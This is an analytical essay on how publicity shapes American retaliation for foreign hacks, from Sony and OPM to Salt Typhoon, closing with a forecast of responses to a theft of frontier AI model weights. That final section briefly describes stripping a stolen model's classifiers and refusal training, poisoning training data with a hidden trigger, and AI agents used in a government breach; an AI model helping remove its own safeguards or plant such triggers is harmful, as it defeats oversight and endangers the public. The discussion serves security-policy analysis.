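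*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack but would go further as deaths and economic damage increased, with no clear threshold at which they suddenly favored force. The World, a radio program's news site, noted that respondents treated billions of dollars in damage about as seriously as several deaths. That fits poorly with the Kreps and Das experiment, in which even $30 billion in stolen savings produced far less support for airstrikes than deaths did, although those deaths numbered in the hundreds or thousands.

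In Leal and Musgrave's study, respondents wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. The attackers' reasons and their choice of target, whether a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less than the attack itself. Voters may therefore care little about the official distinction between espionage and commercial theft. If so, a president who explains that a hack was only spying is more likely to persuade diplomats than the public. But the attacks in the study did visible damage, and people might think differently about hackers who only copied files.

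### Anger and lethal attacks

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, including 180 in a pilot. The study used fake breaking-news videos meant to make invented attacks feel real. In the main experiment, in October 2018, some people saw a report that an unidentified attacker had derailed a train, killing seven passengers. Others saw a report that an attack on the railway's headquarters had led to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In each case, half of the videos blamed hackers and half blamed a conventional terrorist attack. A fifth group saw no video.

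The participants then rated their anger and their support for missile strikes and cyberattacks on the perpetrators, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were as follows.

| What people watched | Support for strikes, United States | Anger, United States | Support for strikes, all three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers derail a train | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Terrorists derail a train by conventional means | 3.21 | 2.68 | 3.42 |
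| Hackers steal money | 2.95 | 1.90 | 3.02 |
| Terrorists steal money by conventional means | 3.07 | 2.30 | 3.23 |
| No video | 3.45 | 1.54 | 3.33 |

In the three countries combined, people who had watched the hackers steal money were the least supportive of strikes. After adjustment for age, politics and other traits, their support was about 0.4 points lower than that of people who had watched the conventional derailment. For people who had watched hackers cause the derailment, the gap was 0.15 points and could have been due to chance. Shandler and his colleagues concluded that a cyberattack has to kill before it produces the same demand for revenge as ordinary terrorism. They also found that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, linked the videos to support for strikes.

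None of the videos changed Americans' support for strikes by a statistically significant amount. British and Israeli participants account for most of the effect in the combined results. Americans' politics mattered more than the videos. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale raised support for strikes by about 0.2 points, so the difference in support between the two ends of the scale was more than four times the largest gap between the American groups that watched a video.

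The people who saw no video are a puzzle for the theory about anger because, in the American sample, they were the least angry but the most supportive of strikes. Shandler and his colleagues suggest that these people imagined a terrible attack when asked about one they had not seen, and a follow-up experiment with 737 people supported that explanation. This means that people can support retaliation without being angry, and that detailed news of a modest hack may reduce the demand for force because the facts are less frightening than what people had imagined.

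### How sure people need to be

Doubts about the evidence affected several of the government's decisions, most clearly after the Sony and OPM hacks. Kreps and Das told some respondents that Russia was "probably" responsible and others that it was "almost certainly" responsible. The difference had no appreciable effect on support for retaliation, though Kreps and Das had expected greater certainty to increase it. Support for sanctions, a cyberattack or airstrikes did rise by about 6 points when respondents read that both parties supported the assessment.

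The effect is small, but it applied to every kind of retaliation, whereas deaths affected support only for airstrikes. The experiment implies that a dispute like the one between President Trump and his secretary of state over SolarWinds would slightly weaken public support for punishment. However, Kreps and Das tested disagreement between the parties, not within one administration.

In a 2024 study, Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of scenarios that gave officials' certainty as a percentage. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent sure that China had carried out an attack in one scenario, and 40 percent sure that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, people began to support retaliation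 when officials were about 60 percent sure.

People needed less certainty to favor retaliating against a rival than against an ally. At 50 percent certainty, for example, they leaned more towards retaliating against China than against Britain. The researchers think that when a technical question is complicated, people fall back on what they already believe about a country, and Republicans did so more than Democrats.

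A 60 percent threshold is difficult to apply to real accusations because American officials rarely give percentages, instead using phrases such as "likely" or "leading suspect". If people cannot distinguish "probably" from "almost certainly", as Kreps and Das suspect, they cannot reliably tell whether officials have reached the threshold. They may rely even more on their opinion of the accused country, or on whether politicians they trust accept the accusation.

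In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) describe an experiment that varied the means of an attack, its effects, how sure officials were about the culprit and when they named it. Certainty and timing, which together they call an attack's covertness, affected support for retaliation the most. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, and they found no evidence that its material consequences mattered.

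This contradicts the other experiments, in which deaths made people more aggressive. One possible reason is that the studies measured different things. People may want some response to any hack but support airstrikes only after lethal ones, which would also explain why deaths had no effect on support for sanctions in the Kreps and Das study.

The same two researchers later separated the decision to retaliate from the choice of how hard to hit. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, about attacks that a foreign state could deny because it used hackers or because another group acted for it. A state can deny an attack even when everyone knows it was responsible. The cadets were more likely to favor retaliation for deniable attacks than for open ones, but they chose milder forms of it.

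Sukin and Hedgecock's explanation is that a government that ignores a deniable attack invites more of them, while hitting only the hired group does its sponsor little harm. That gives the victim a reason to escalate, but harsh retaliation would look disproportionate to audiences at home and abroad. Washington's sanctions on a Sichuan contractor over Salt Typhoon were also a mild response to a state that denied involvement. But cadets are training to be officers and have thought more about deterrence than most voters, so their answers may be a better guide to the advice a president would get from the military than to public pressure.

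### From survey answers to pressure on a president

A person who supports sanctions in a survey may not care whether the president imposes them. In 2022, 73 percent of Americans told the Chicago Council that cyberattacks were a critical threat, up from 53 percent in 2010. AP-NORC's *The public is highly concerned about cyber-attacks on the United States* (2021) found that most Americans were concerned and that many saw the Chinese and Russian governments as a big threat. Yet a 2020 study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Carly Wayne, cited by Hedgecock and Sukin, found that individuals' concern about cybersecurity was low and hard to change. People may readily agree that hacking is a threat when a pollster asks, but otherwise think about it very little.

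The surveys also make retaliation seem to have few drawbacks. *Wargames as Data* (2023), a paper on research methods, points out that survey experiments are short, so people may answer without weighing the consequences, and that respondents tend to describe their ideals rather than what they would do. The surveys leave out how the adversary might respond, such as the Chinese reprisals that worried Obama's and Trump's officials. The 2024 study of certainty did mention the risk of escalation, but neither the polls on OPM and SolarWinds nor the Kreps and Das experiment told people how retaliation might hurt them. Support for sanctions would probably fall if the question mentioned higher prices or lost jobs.

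Real hacks also become public in pieces, whereas participants in an experiment learn at once who did what and how many people suffered. After SolarWinds, the reported number of victims shrank as investigators learned more, and the formal accusation came months later. By then many people had presumably stopped following the story.

Kreps and Das think public opinion could still matter. Investigators need time to identify a hacker, which gives leaders a chance to gauge the public mood before they act. There is also no settled procedure for responding to a hack, so officials who disagree may choose the option they think is popular.

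The most direct evidence that politicians follow public opinion on such matters comes from Israel. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, recounts experiments that Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran on members of the Israeli parliament rather than online volunteers. The members were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. But the experiments were about war, which voters notice and remember. They don't show that an American president would fear voters over sanctions on a Chinese contractor.

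The OPM breach suggests that public support for retaliation may not put much pressure on a president. In the Vormetric poll, 92 percent of respondents wanted the government to react to such thefts, but the Obama administration announced no penalty. Obama could not run for president again, and the poll did not ask whether anyone would hold his restraint against him or his party. A better measure of pressure would ask one group to judge a president who did nothing and another to judge a president who imposed sanctions, then compare their opinions.

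### Opinion on China and AI in 2026

By early December 2026, no pollster appeared to have asked Americans how the government should respond to the theft of AI technology, despite the public accusations against Moonshot and other Chinese companies. The closest survey questions were about competition with China and the dangers of AI.

More than a third of Americans saw China, rather than the United States, as the world leader in AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). The news came two days after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5. The survey does not show whether people who believe China is already ahead are less inclined to think its companies got there by copying American models, or more alarmed by the copying.

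Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports on a Politico poll from September, about a week after the security agencies' advisory on distillation. Sixty-three percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind to reduce that danger. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over China and other countries. They would be the likeliest audience for a politician who called for punishing a theft that narrowed that lead.

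Americans were also becoming less hostile to China. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) found that more than half supported cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. The Chicago Council published it on 21 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington. If people judge an accusation partly by their opinion of the accused country, as the 2024 study found, warmer views of China should make them want stronger evidence before supporting retaliation.

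## What publicity changed and what it left unchanged

All five cases, from the Sony hack to the copying of American AI models, brought public demands for a response, but only three led to an announced penalty. Russia's 2016 hacking of Democratic Party emails is a useful sixth case. Day counts in the table start from the first prominent public report of each case.

| Case | Who revealed it | Kind of hack | Days to official attribution | Days to first announced penalty | Penalty | Reason officials gave |
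|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2014 | The hackers | Destructive attack, with leaks and threats | 25 | 39 | Sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten people | Destruction and coercion had crossed a threshold |
| OPM, 2015 | OPM | Espionage | 21 for "leading suspect"; 1,204 for an open accusation | None | None | Spying is normal between states; an accusation would expose intelligence sources |
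| Election emails, 2016 | The victim and its security company | Espionage, then publication of the stolen files | 115 | 198 | Sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies; 35 expulsions | Election interference; harassment of American diplomats |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A security company that was also a victim | Espionage | 23 for "likely Russian"; 123 for the SVR by name | 123 | Sanctions on six technology companies, a bond ban, ten expulsions | Scale, risk of disruption, cost to private victims |
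| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | The press | Espionage | About 20 | 104 | Sanctions on one Chinese company | Harm to critical infrastructure |
| Copying of AI models, 2026 | The American companies | Distillation through fake accounts | About 60 for Chinese entities in general; about 150 for Moonshot | None by early December | None | Penalties were "on the table" if the copying amounted to theft |

Some of these counts depend on the start date. The Salt Typhoon count starts on 5 October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal named AT&T and Verizon. Starting from the Washington Post's report in late August would add about 40 days. Mike Pompeo blamed Russia for SolarWinds after five days, but President Trump contradicted him the next day. The 1,204-day count for OPM ends with John Bolton's remark in 2018, after the president who decided not to punish China had left office.

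### Rival explanations

The think tank FDD (2020) charted American sanctions and indictments over hacking by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It asked whether differences in the American response came from the type of operation, the available evidence or the relationship with each country. Publicity and a change of president could also explain them.

Publicity alone cannot explain the pattern of penalties, because all of these hacks were major news. The OPM breach exposed about 22 million people and drew no penalty, while SolarWinds, which about half of Americans had barely noticed, drew one of the broadest penalties. The best evidence that publicity mattered is the contrast between the responses to the Sony and Las Vegas Sands hacks, but the nuclear talks with Iran could also explain that contrast.

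The kind of harm explains Sony and OPM well, and it also fits several less publicized cases. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022) examines five Russian and Chinese spying campaigns against American government networks, from the Moonlight Maze intrusions of the late 1990s to OPM. Policymakers judged that stolen secrets, however damaging in the long run, did less immediate harm than a destructive attack would. Few Americans have heard of Moonlight Maze, while OPM was widely publicized, so officials' restraint evidently did not depend on publicity. But Biden punished the SolarWinds hack even though it was spying. The copying of AI models looks more like commercial theft, which Washington says it will not tolerate, yet nobody had been penalized for it by early December 2026.

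How much the United States had to lose by retaliating fits more of the cases. It had almost no trade or diplomacy with North Korea to protect, and it acted within six weeks. It had a great deal to lose with China, and it announced no penalty over OPM, the Exchange hack or the copying of AI models. Over Salt Typhoon, it froze one contractor's American assets. Russia falls in between. Biden sanctioned it but said he could have gone further. Albania also had little to lose when it swiftly expelled Iran's diplomats after Iran launched destructive attacks on its systems in 2022.

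The weakness of this explanation is that a commentator can nearly always find something at stake after a government has held back. It also predicts more restraint towards China than Washington has shown. The Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, when Trump was about to meet Xi. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) notes that prosecutors have charged hackers from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria, including countries with which Washington had much to lose. The stakes probably affect whom the government penalizes, and how heavily, more than whether it acts at all.

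The need to protect evidence helps to explain the silence over OPM, but little else. The FBI accused North Korea while withholding much of what it knew, and the White House accused Moonshot without explaining how it knew. For SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, private companies and reporters had already published enough to make an accusation plausible. Secrecy doesn't explain the lack of a penalty either, since the Treasury can sanction a company on other grounds, as officials considered doing in 2015.

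A new president's wish to differ from his predecessor may help explain the response to SolarWinds, because Biden had criticized Trump's passivity before taking office. It explains the other cases less well. Trump's incoming team promised a tougher response to Salt Typhoon and then shelved the sanctions. Changes of president also seem to matter because an outgoing president can impose a penalty and leave his successor to deal with the other country's reply. Obama punished Russia 22 days before leaving office, and Biden sanctioned the Salt Typhoon contractor three days before leaving.

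Six cases are too few to decide among five explanations. Sony fits all of them except the change of president, so it is little help in determining which one mattered. "None" in the table also means none that the public could see, and one secret operation against China in 2015 would change the comparison. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, complain that writers on cyber conflict draw dramatic conclusions from a handful of observations. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the federal government has attributed to hackers working for foreign states, and most of these campaigns never became famous.

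### The Russian hacks of the 2016 election

On 7 October 2016, the US government officially blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, almost four months after the security company CrowdStrike had blamed Russian intelligence. WikiLeaks had begun publishing the committee's emails in July, three days before the party's convention. The government's announcement competed for attention with a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women, which the Washington Post published the same afternoon.

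At a press conference in December, Obama said he had delayed because people would have seen any White House statement before the vote as partisan, and because he wanted to protect confidence in the election. He had privately told Vladimir Putin in September to stop. A Senate inquiry later gave similar reasons and added that officials had been slow to firmly attribute the hacks. Publicity therefore worked against a quick response, because a penalty would have looked more like help for Hillary Clinton as the hacks became a bigger campaign issue.

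That reason mostly stopped applying on 8 November, but Obama didn't impose penalties until 51 days later. On 29 December he expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency and its domestic security service, among others. Trump, who was about to succeed him, doubted that Russia was responsible and might not have imposed any penalty if Obama had left the matter to him.

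The kind of harm also matters. Publishing a political party's emails during a campaign goes beyond the ordinary spying of copying them, and officials justified the penalties as a reply to interference. Diplomacy may have affected the timing. The United States was negotiating with Russia over a ceasefire in Syria that September and suspended the talks on 3 October, four days before it accused Moscow, though the dates could be a coincidence.

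In 2017 Congress took a step it had not taken after Sony or OPM and passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, with five votes against in the two chambers combined. According to Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare*, the law required cyber sanctions that had previously been left to the president. Trump signed it but complained about its flaws. Outrage over a hack had limited a president's freedom, but only after more than a year and through legislation. It is not clear that voters wanted this, since a survey cited in *Responding to uncertainty* found that people preferred restraint after electoral interference.

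The Justice Department has not consistently kept hacking charges sealed around summits. In June 2018, its charges over the Sony hack remained sealed while Trump met Kim Jong Un. A month later, it publicly charged Russian military intelligence officers over the 2016 election hacks, three days before Trump met Putin in Helsinki.

### Counting many incidents

Larger collections of incidents are less biased toward famous cases, though they have other problems. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 of them, about a third, the target retaliated with a cyber operation within a year. Fifty-four of those replies were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly overloading it. Twenty-five of the other 35 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American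 networks. Replies were rarely more severe than the original operation.

These numbers need some caution because Valeriano and Jensen also give 89 as the number of disruptive operations and 35 as the number of destructive ones, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. Their count of replies leaves out sanctions and criminal charges, so it would not include the penalties for the Sony hack. Even so, their general finding that states mostly respond in proportion or not at all fits the American cases.

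Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the data, which covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them. None scores above six on a ten-point severity scale, on which ten means mass deaths. Only 2.8 percent won any concession from the target. Neither version can measure the effect of publicity, because researchers built both from incidents that had become public. Hacks that stayed secret are missing, along with governments' responses to them.

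In an early analysis of incident data on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, most features of a hack had no significant effect on relations between the two countries. The exception was an attempt to change the other state's behaviour, which may be what provokes governments. The Sony hack, in which North Korea tried to stop a film, fits that finding. The analysis also found that the United States tended to answer Chinese hacking with diplomacy, as it did in September 2015.

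Attackers' choices about whether to publicize a hack further complicate the comparison. UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* summarizes research by Evan Perkoski and Michael Poznansky, who found that whether hackers claim an attack depends on what they want from it and on whether they are a state or a group such as terrorists. Hackers who want to frighten a victim need to be noticed, while spies do best undetected. The Sony hackers publicized their attack under an invented name, so they could make threats and North Korea could deny involvement. Coercive hacks therefore tend to be more public and more provocative than spying, and a simple comparison will attribute some of the effect of coercion to publicity.

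The newest figures are European. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports 179 operations against targets in the European Union in 2025, down from 211 the year before, and counts 17 political responses by Germany, 9 by France, 8 by Italy and 6 by Poland. These totals can't be used to calculate a response rate, because a government may respond to an old hack or respond to the same hack twice. Only one incident, an intrusion into the Czech foreign ministry that began in 2022, drew a political response involving more than one member state.

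Governments can also take months to officially assign blame after the press has named a suspect. News reports suggested soon after the August 2024 intrusion into German air traffic control that Russia was responsible, but Germany did not officially blame a Russian state group until 2025.

EuRepoC, the research project behind these figures, collects news reports about each incident and rates its intensity. Its most heavily reported incident of 2025 was the ransomware attack that disrupted European airports in September, with 392 reports but an intensity of only 2.7. Researchers could use this data to compare hacks of similar severity that received very different coverage, which would test the effect of publicity much better than a handful of American cases.

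### Whether, how openly and how fast

When officials said in 2015 that they would retaliate for the OPM breach, Segal pointed out that they had not decided whether the response would be symbolic or substantial, public or secret, and soon or much later. Publicity could affect any of these choices without affecting the others.

The evidence that publicity affects whether the government retaliates at all is weak. Publicity probably mattered after the Sony hack, and it mattered after SolarWinds mainly because Biden had made promises on television and in speeches that would have been awkward to break. The OPM hack shows that a president can go through months of coverage without retaliating. Unpunished hacks were not noticeably less famous than punished ones.

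Publicity has more influence on how openly the government acts. *Public Secrets* argues that attackers and defenders choose among several degrees of openness, not just secrecy or disclosure. According to Admiral Rogers, the government responded openly to the Sony attack because of the publicity, though the sanctions were largely symbolic. Valeriano and Jensen write that Obama's response to Chinese hacking included covert retaliation alongside the 2015 agreement, though they give no details. If they are right, the public saw only the negotiated part of his response.

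Secret responses have become easier since then. In 2018 Congress authorized the military to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against continuing campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Friedman explains that American cyber forces now continuously try to disrupt foreign hackers before they reach American networks. Because these operations are not responses to particular hacks, even an insider might struggle to say whether Salt Typhoon had led to retaliation.

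The most suggestive pattern in the table is how quickly officials pointed to a culprit in publicized hacks. They did so 25 days after the Sony attack, 21 days after OPM's announcement, 23 days after the SolarWinds disclosure and about 20 days after the Journal's story on Salt Typhoon. Clapper took a year to name Iran for the Sands attack, which had stayed mostly out of the news. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* finds that official accusations and criminal charges tend to come later than leaks from officials or claims by the hackers themselves. It counts from the start of the hack, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

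The three-week gap may roughly reflect how long investigators need, or how long officials can keep declining to comment. The Exchange hack is a reason to be careful about generalizing from it. Microsoft blamed China on the first day, but the White House took 139 days to do the same, partly because it was assembling a joint statement with allies. Penalties followed no regular interval. They came after 39, 104, 123 and 198 days, and their timing seems to have depended more on elections, changes of president and other disputes with the same country than on news coverage.

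### When officials want the publicity

Officials sometimes publicize a hack because they want to act or have already decided to. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) recounts how Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents in April 2018 outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with hacking equipment in their car. The Dutch government expelled them but kept the story secret until October, almost six months later. Because nothing had leaked, it could choose when to go public and coordinate with Britain.

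Egloff and Smeets also describe the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 as a way to build leverage. Prosecutors unsealed it while the two governments were preparing for a presidential summit, and it moved hacking higher on the agenda. An agency may also have narrower motives, since a well-publicized success can help it defend its budget. Rupp and Paulus compared 164 official public attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, and 109 were American, too many to be explained by headlines alone.

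But officials lose much of this control once a story is out. Egloff and Smeets warn that security companies will usually keep a victim's name secret while the press will not, and that media pressure can quickly narrow a government's choices about how and when to name the attacker. They advise officials to prepare for a leak.

In most of the American cases, someone outside the government broke the story, so officials did not create the publicity to justify a penalty. They did choose when to make the formal accusation. The Biden administration named the SVR on the day it announced the sanctions, which suggests that it had already settled on the penalty. In 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot a day after Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, but no penalty followed, so an accusation does not prove that officials have decided to act.

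Many sanctions now come before the public knows about the hacking, whereas in the Sony case the publicity came first. Friedman describes sanctions and prosecutions as routine instruments of American policy rather than occasional replies to particular hacks. When the Treasury sanctions a little-known contractor, most people may first learn of the hacking from its press release. Counting such cases as publicity followed by punishment would reverse the order of events.

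## What a revealed theft of frontier model weights might provoke

By early December 2026, no government had publicly accused another of stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Any forecast of the American response therefore has to draw on earlier hacks and on how weights differ from personnel files or phone records. The nearest comparison is the 2026 dispute over distillation, in which Chinese firms trained their own models on American models' answers. Stealing the weights would go further, because the thief would have the American model itself.

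### What the thief would have

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI company, because reproducing them would take the same computing power, data and improvements in method that the company paid for. Someone who has the weights can use the model with only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the design of the network that the weights fit into. An expert may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

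Running one copy of a stolen model takes fairly few chips. American companies do not publish the size of their best models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, a common compressed format, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Serving millions of customers would take thousands more, but a few dozen could run a stolen model for a small group of hackers or researchers.

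The thief would also escape most of the developer's restrictions. Companies screen requests with separate programs called classifiers, which a thief who copied only the weights would not have. In 2026 Anthropic sold its Fable 5 model to the public but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer of these safeguards, only to invited security partners because of its hacking ability. The two models have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too. The thief could then train the model further to remove its remaining tendency to refuse requests.

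Stolen weights would also make distillation easier. Customers see only the model's final answers, and Anthropic summarizes its models' reasoning partly to make copying harder. Someone running a stolen model on their own machines could read all its reasoning, record the probability it gave to every possible next word, and query it as much as the hardware allowed.

The thief would not learn from the weights how to build the next model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a spy cannot take it in a single file. The thief would not get later versions either. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year (*Chinese Acquisition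 of AI Technology*, 2026). A stolen model might therefore stay ahead of the thief's own models for only months, unless the thief used it to speed up research.

The thief could not fully trust the model, either. Lohn cited research showing that 250 documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger, and he thought Chinese leaders feared foreign models partly for this reason. A spy agency that used a stolen model on secret material would have to consider whether the American developer had planted such a trigger.

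The company would still have its own copy of the weights, but it could not undo the theft, because nobody could prove that the thief had deleted every copy. A company can change stolen passwords, but withdrawing a model from sale does not affect a copy on someone else's machines. RAND cites two leaks of leading models, at least one of which it calls irreversible. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak led to calls for retaliation, but no foreign state was behind them.

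### How well the companies guard their weights

A company cannot fully isolate the weights of a model that serves customers, because the model has to run on machines those customers can reach. The size of the file gives some protection. A thief could copy 2.8 terabytes in under 40 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 26 days at 10 megabits per second. Companies can therefore give themselves more time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

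RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of security, each of which should defeat a certain kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's rough idea of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
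| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), citing two people familiar with the assessments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

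Anthropic's objection casts doubt on the exact rating, but the company had already conceded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its protections are not meant to stop state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could meet that standard. Anthropic listed ten safeguards, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but withheld its caveats about six of them from the public version.

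Less capable intruders have also got into the companies' systems. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a vendor's platform to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model. The model stayed accessible for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights. In September CBS News reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

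OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try.

Stronger protection would slow the companies' research. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, who handled the responses to SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon for President Biden, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. Anthropic expects theft to become comparatively more attractive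 as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder.

### How the public might find out

The theft would most likely become public through a leak to reporters, judging by Salt Typhoon and by the number of people who would know. The company's security staff, outside investigators, the FBI, several intelligence agencies and congressional committees would probably hear of it within weeks. The Financial Times learned of confidential security ratings from two people, and a theft would interest reporters far more.

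The company might announce the theft, as OPM did in 2015, or prosecutors might reveal it in an indictment. The thief could also publish the weights, as the Sony hackers published stolen emails. Or outsiders might notice that a new foreign model behaved suspiciously like an American one. They would have trouble telling theft from distillation, and many people might believe it was theft, the more dramatic explanation.

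A theft might also never become public, because the company might miss it or everyone who knew might have reasons to keep quiet. Even a company that noticed might be unable to name the thief. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents broke into at least 85 accounts over four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that analysed the attack could not determine which AI model the hackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit.

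### Whether the company would have to report it

A breach at OpenAI in early 2023 shows how easily a company can keep a theft quiet. A hacker got into an online employee discussion forum and took details about the design of the company's technology, but not the models or their code. Executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the FBI or the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach became public when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

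OpenAI's reasoning would not justify keeping quiet about a state's theft of weights, but executives often do not know at first who broke in. If they decide the intruder is probably a lone criminal, they have little reason to call the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, and he and the company disagree about whether his warnings were a reason.

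California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition includes the theft of a frontier model's weights, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. When a spy service quietly copies a model, nobody is hurt at the time, so the company would not have to report it. If the company reported the theft anyway, the law would exempt the report from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries.

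New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered thefts of weights that increased the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so it probably doesn't cover a theft that has injured nobody either. Lohn called both states' reporting requirements "generic" and suggested that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to order AI companies to report breaches. Anthropic has proposed that developers report serious safety incidents to the government soon after they occur.

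Stock-market rules could force a disclosure sooner. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a hack once they judge it material to investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and it could hardly call the theft of its best model immaterial. But the attorney general can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. Both companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which signatories should report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, to the European Commission within about five days. European officials might therefore learn of a theft before Congress does.

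### Spying, commercial theft or a stolen weapon

After the OPM breach, American officials reasoned that states spy on each other and that the United States would have taken the same files from China. By that logic, a Chinese intelligence service could copy an American model to learn what it can do, just as it might photograph a new aircraft. Lohn pointed out in April that outsiders could not test Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn its capabilities. In September, Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He presented the models as a danger to China, and if he believes that, he has an ordinary intelligence reason to steal them.

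The argument that the United States does the same kind of spying is a weaker defence of stealing model weights than it was of the OPM hack. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American spies have less to steal in return. Washington could therefore object to the theft of weights and lose little by following the same rule itself.

A theft of model weights would break the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi if the Chinese government passed the weights to a company. Weights are among the most valuable trade secrets any company owns, and they have an obvious commercial use. But an intelligence service could deny that it meant to help a company, and its intent might remain unclear for months, until a Chinese product appeared that looked like a copy.

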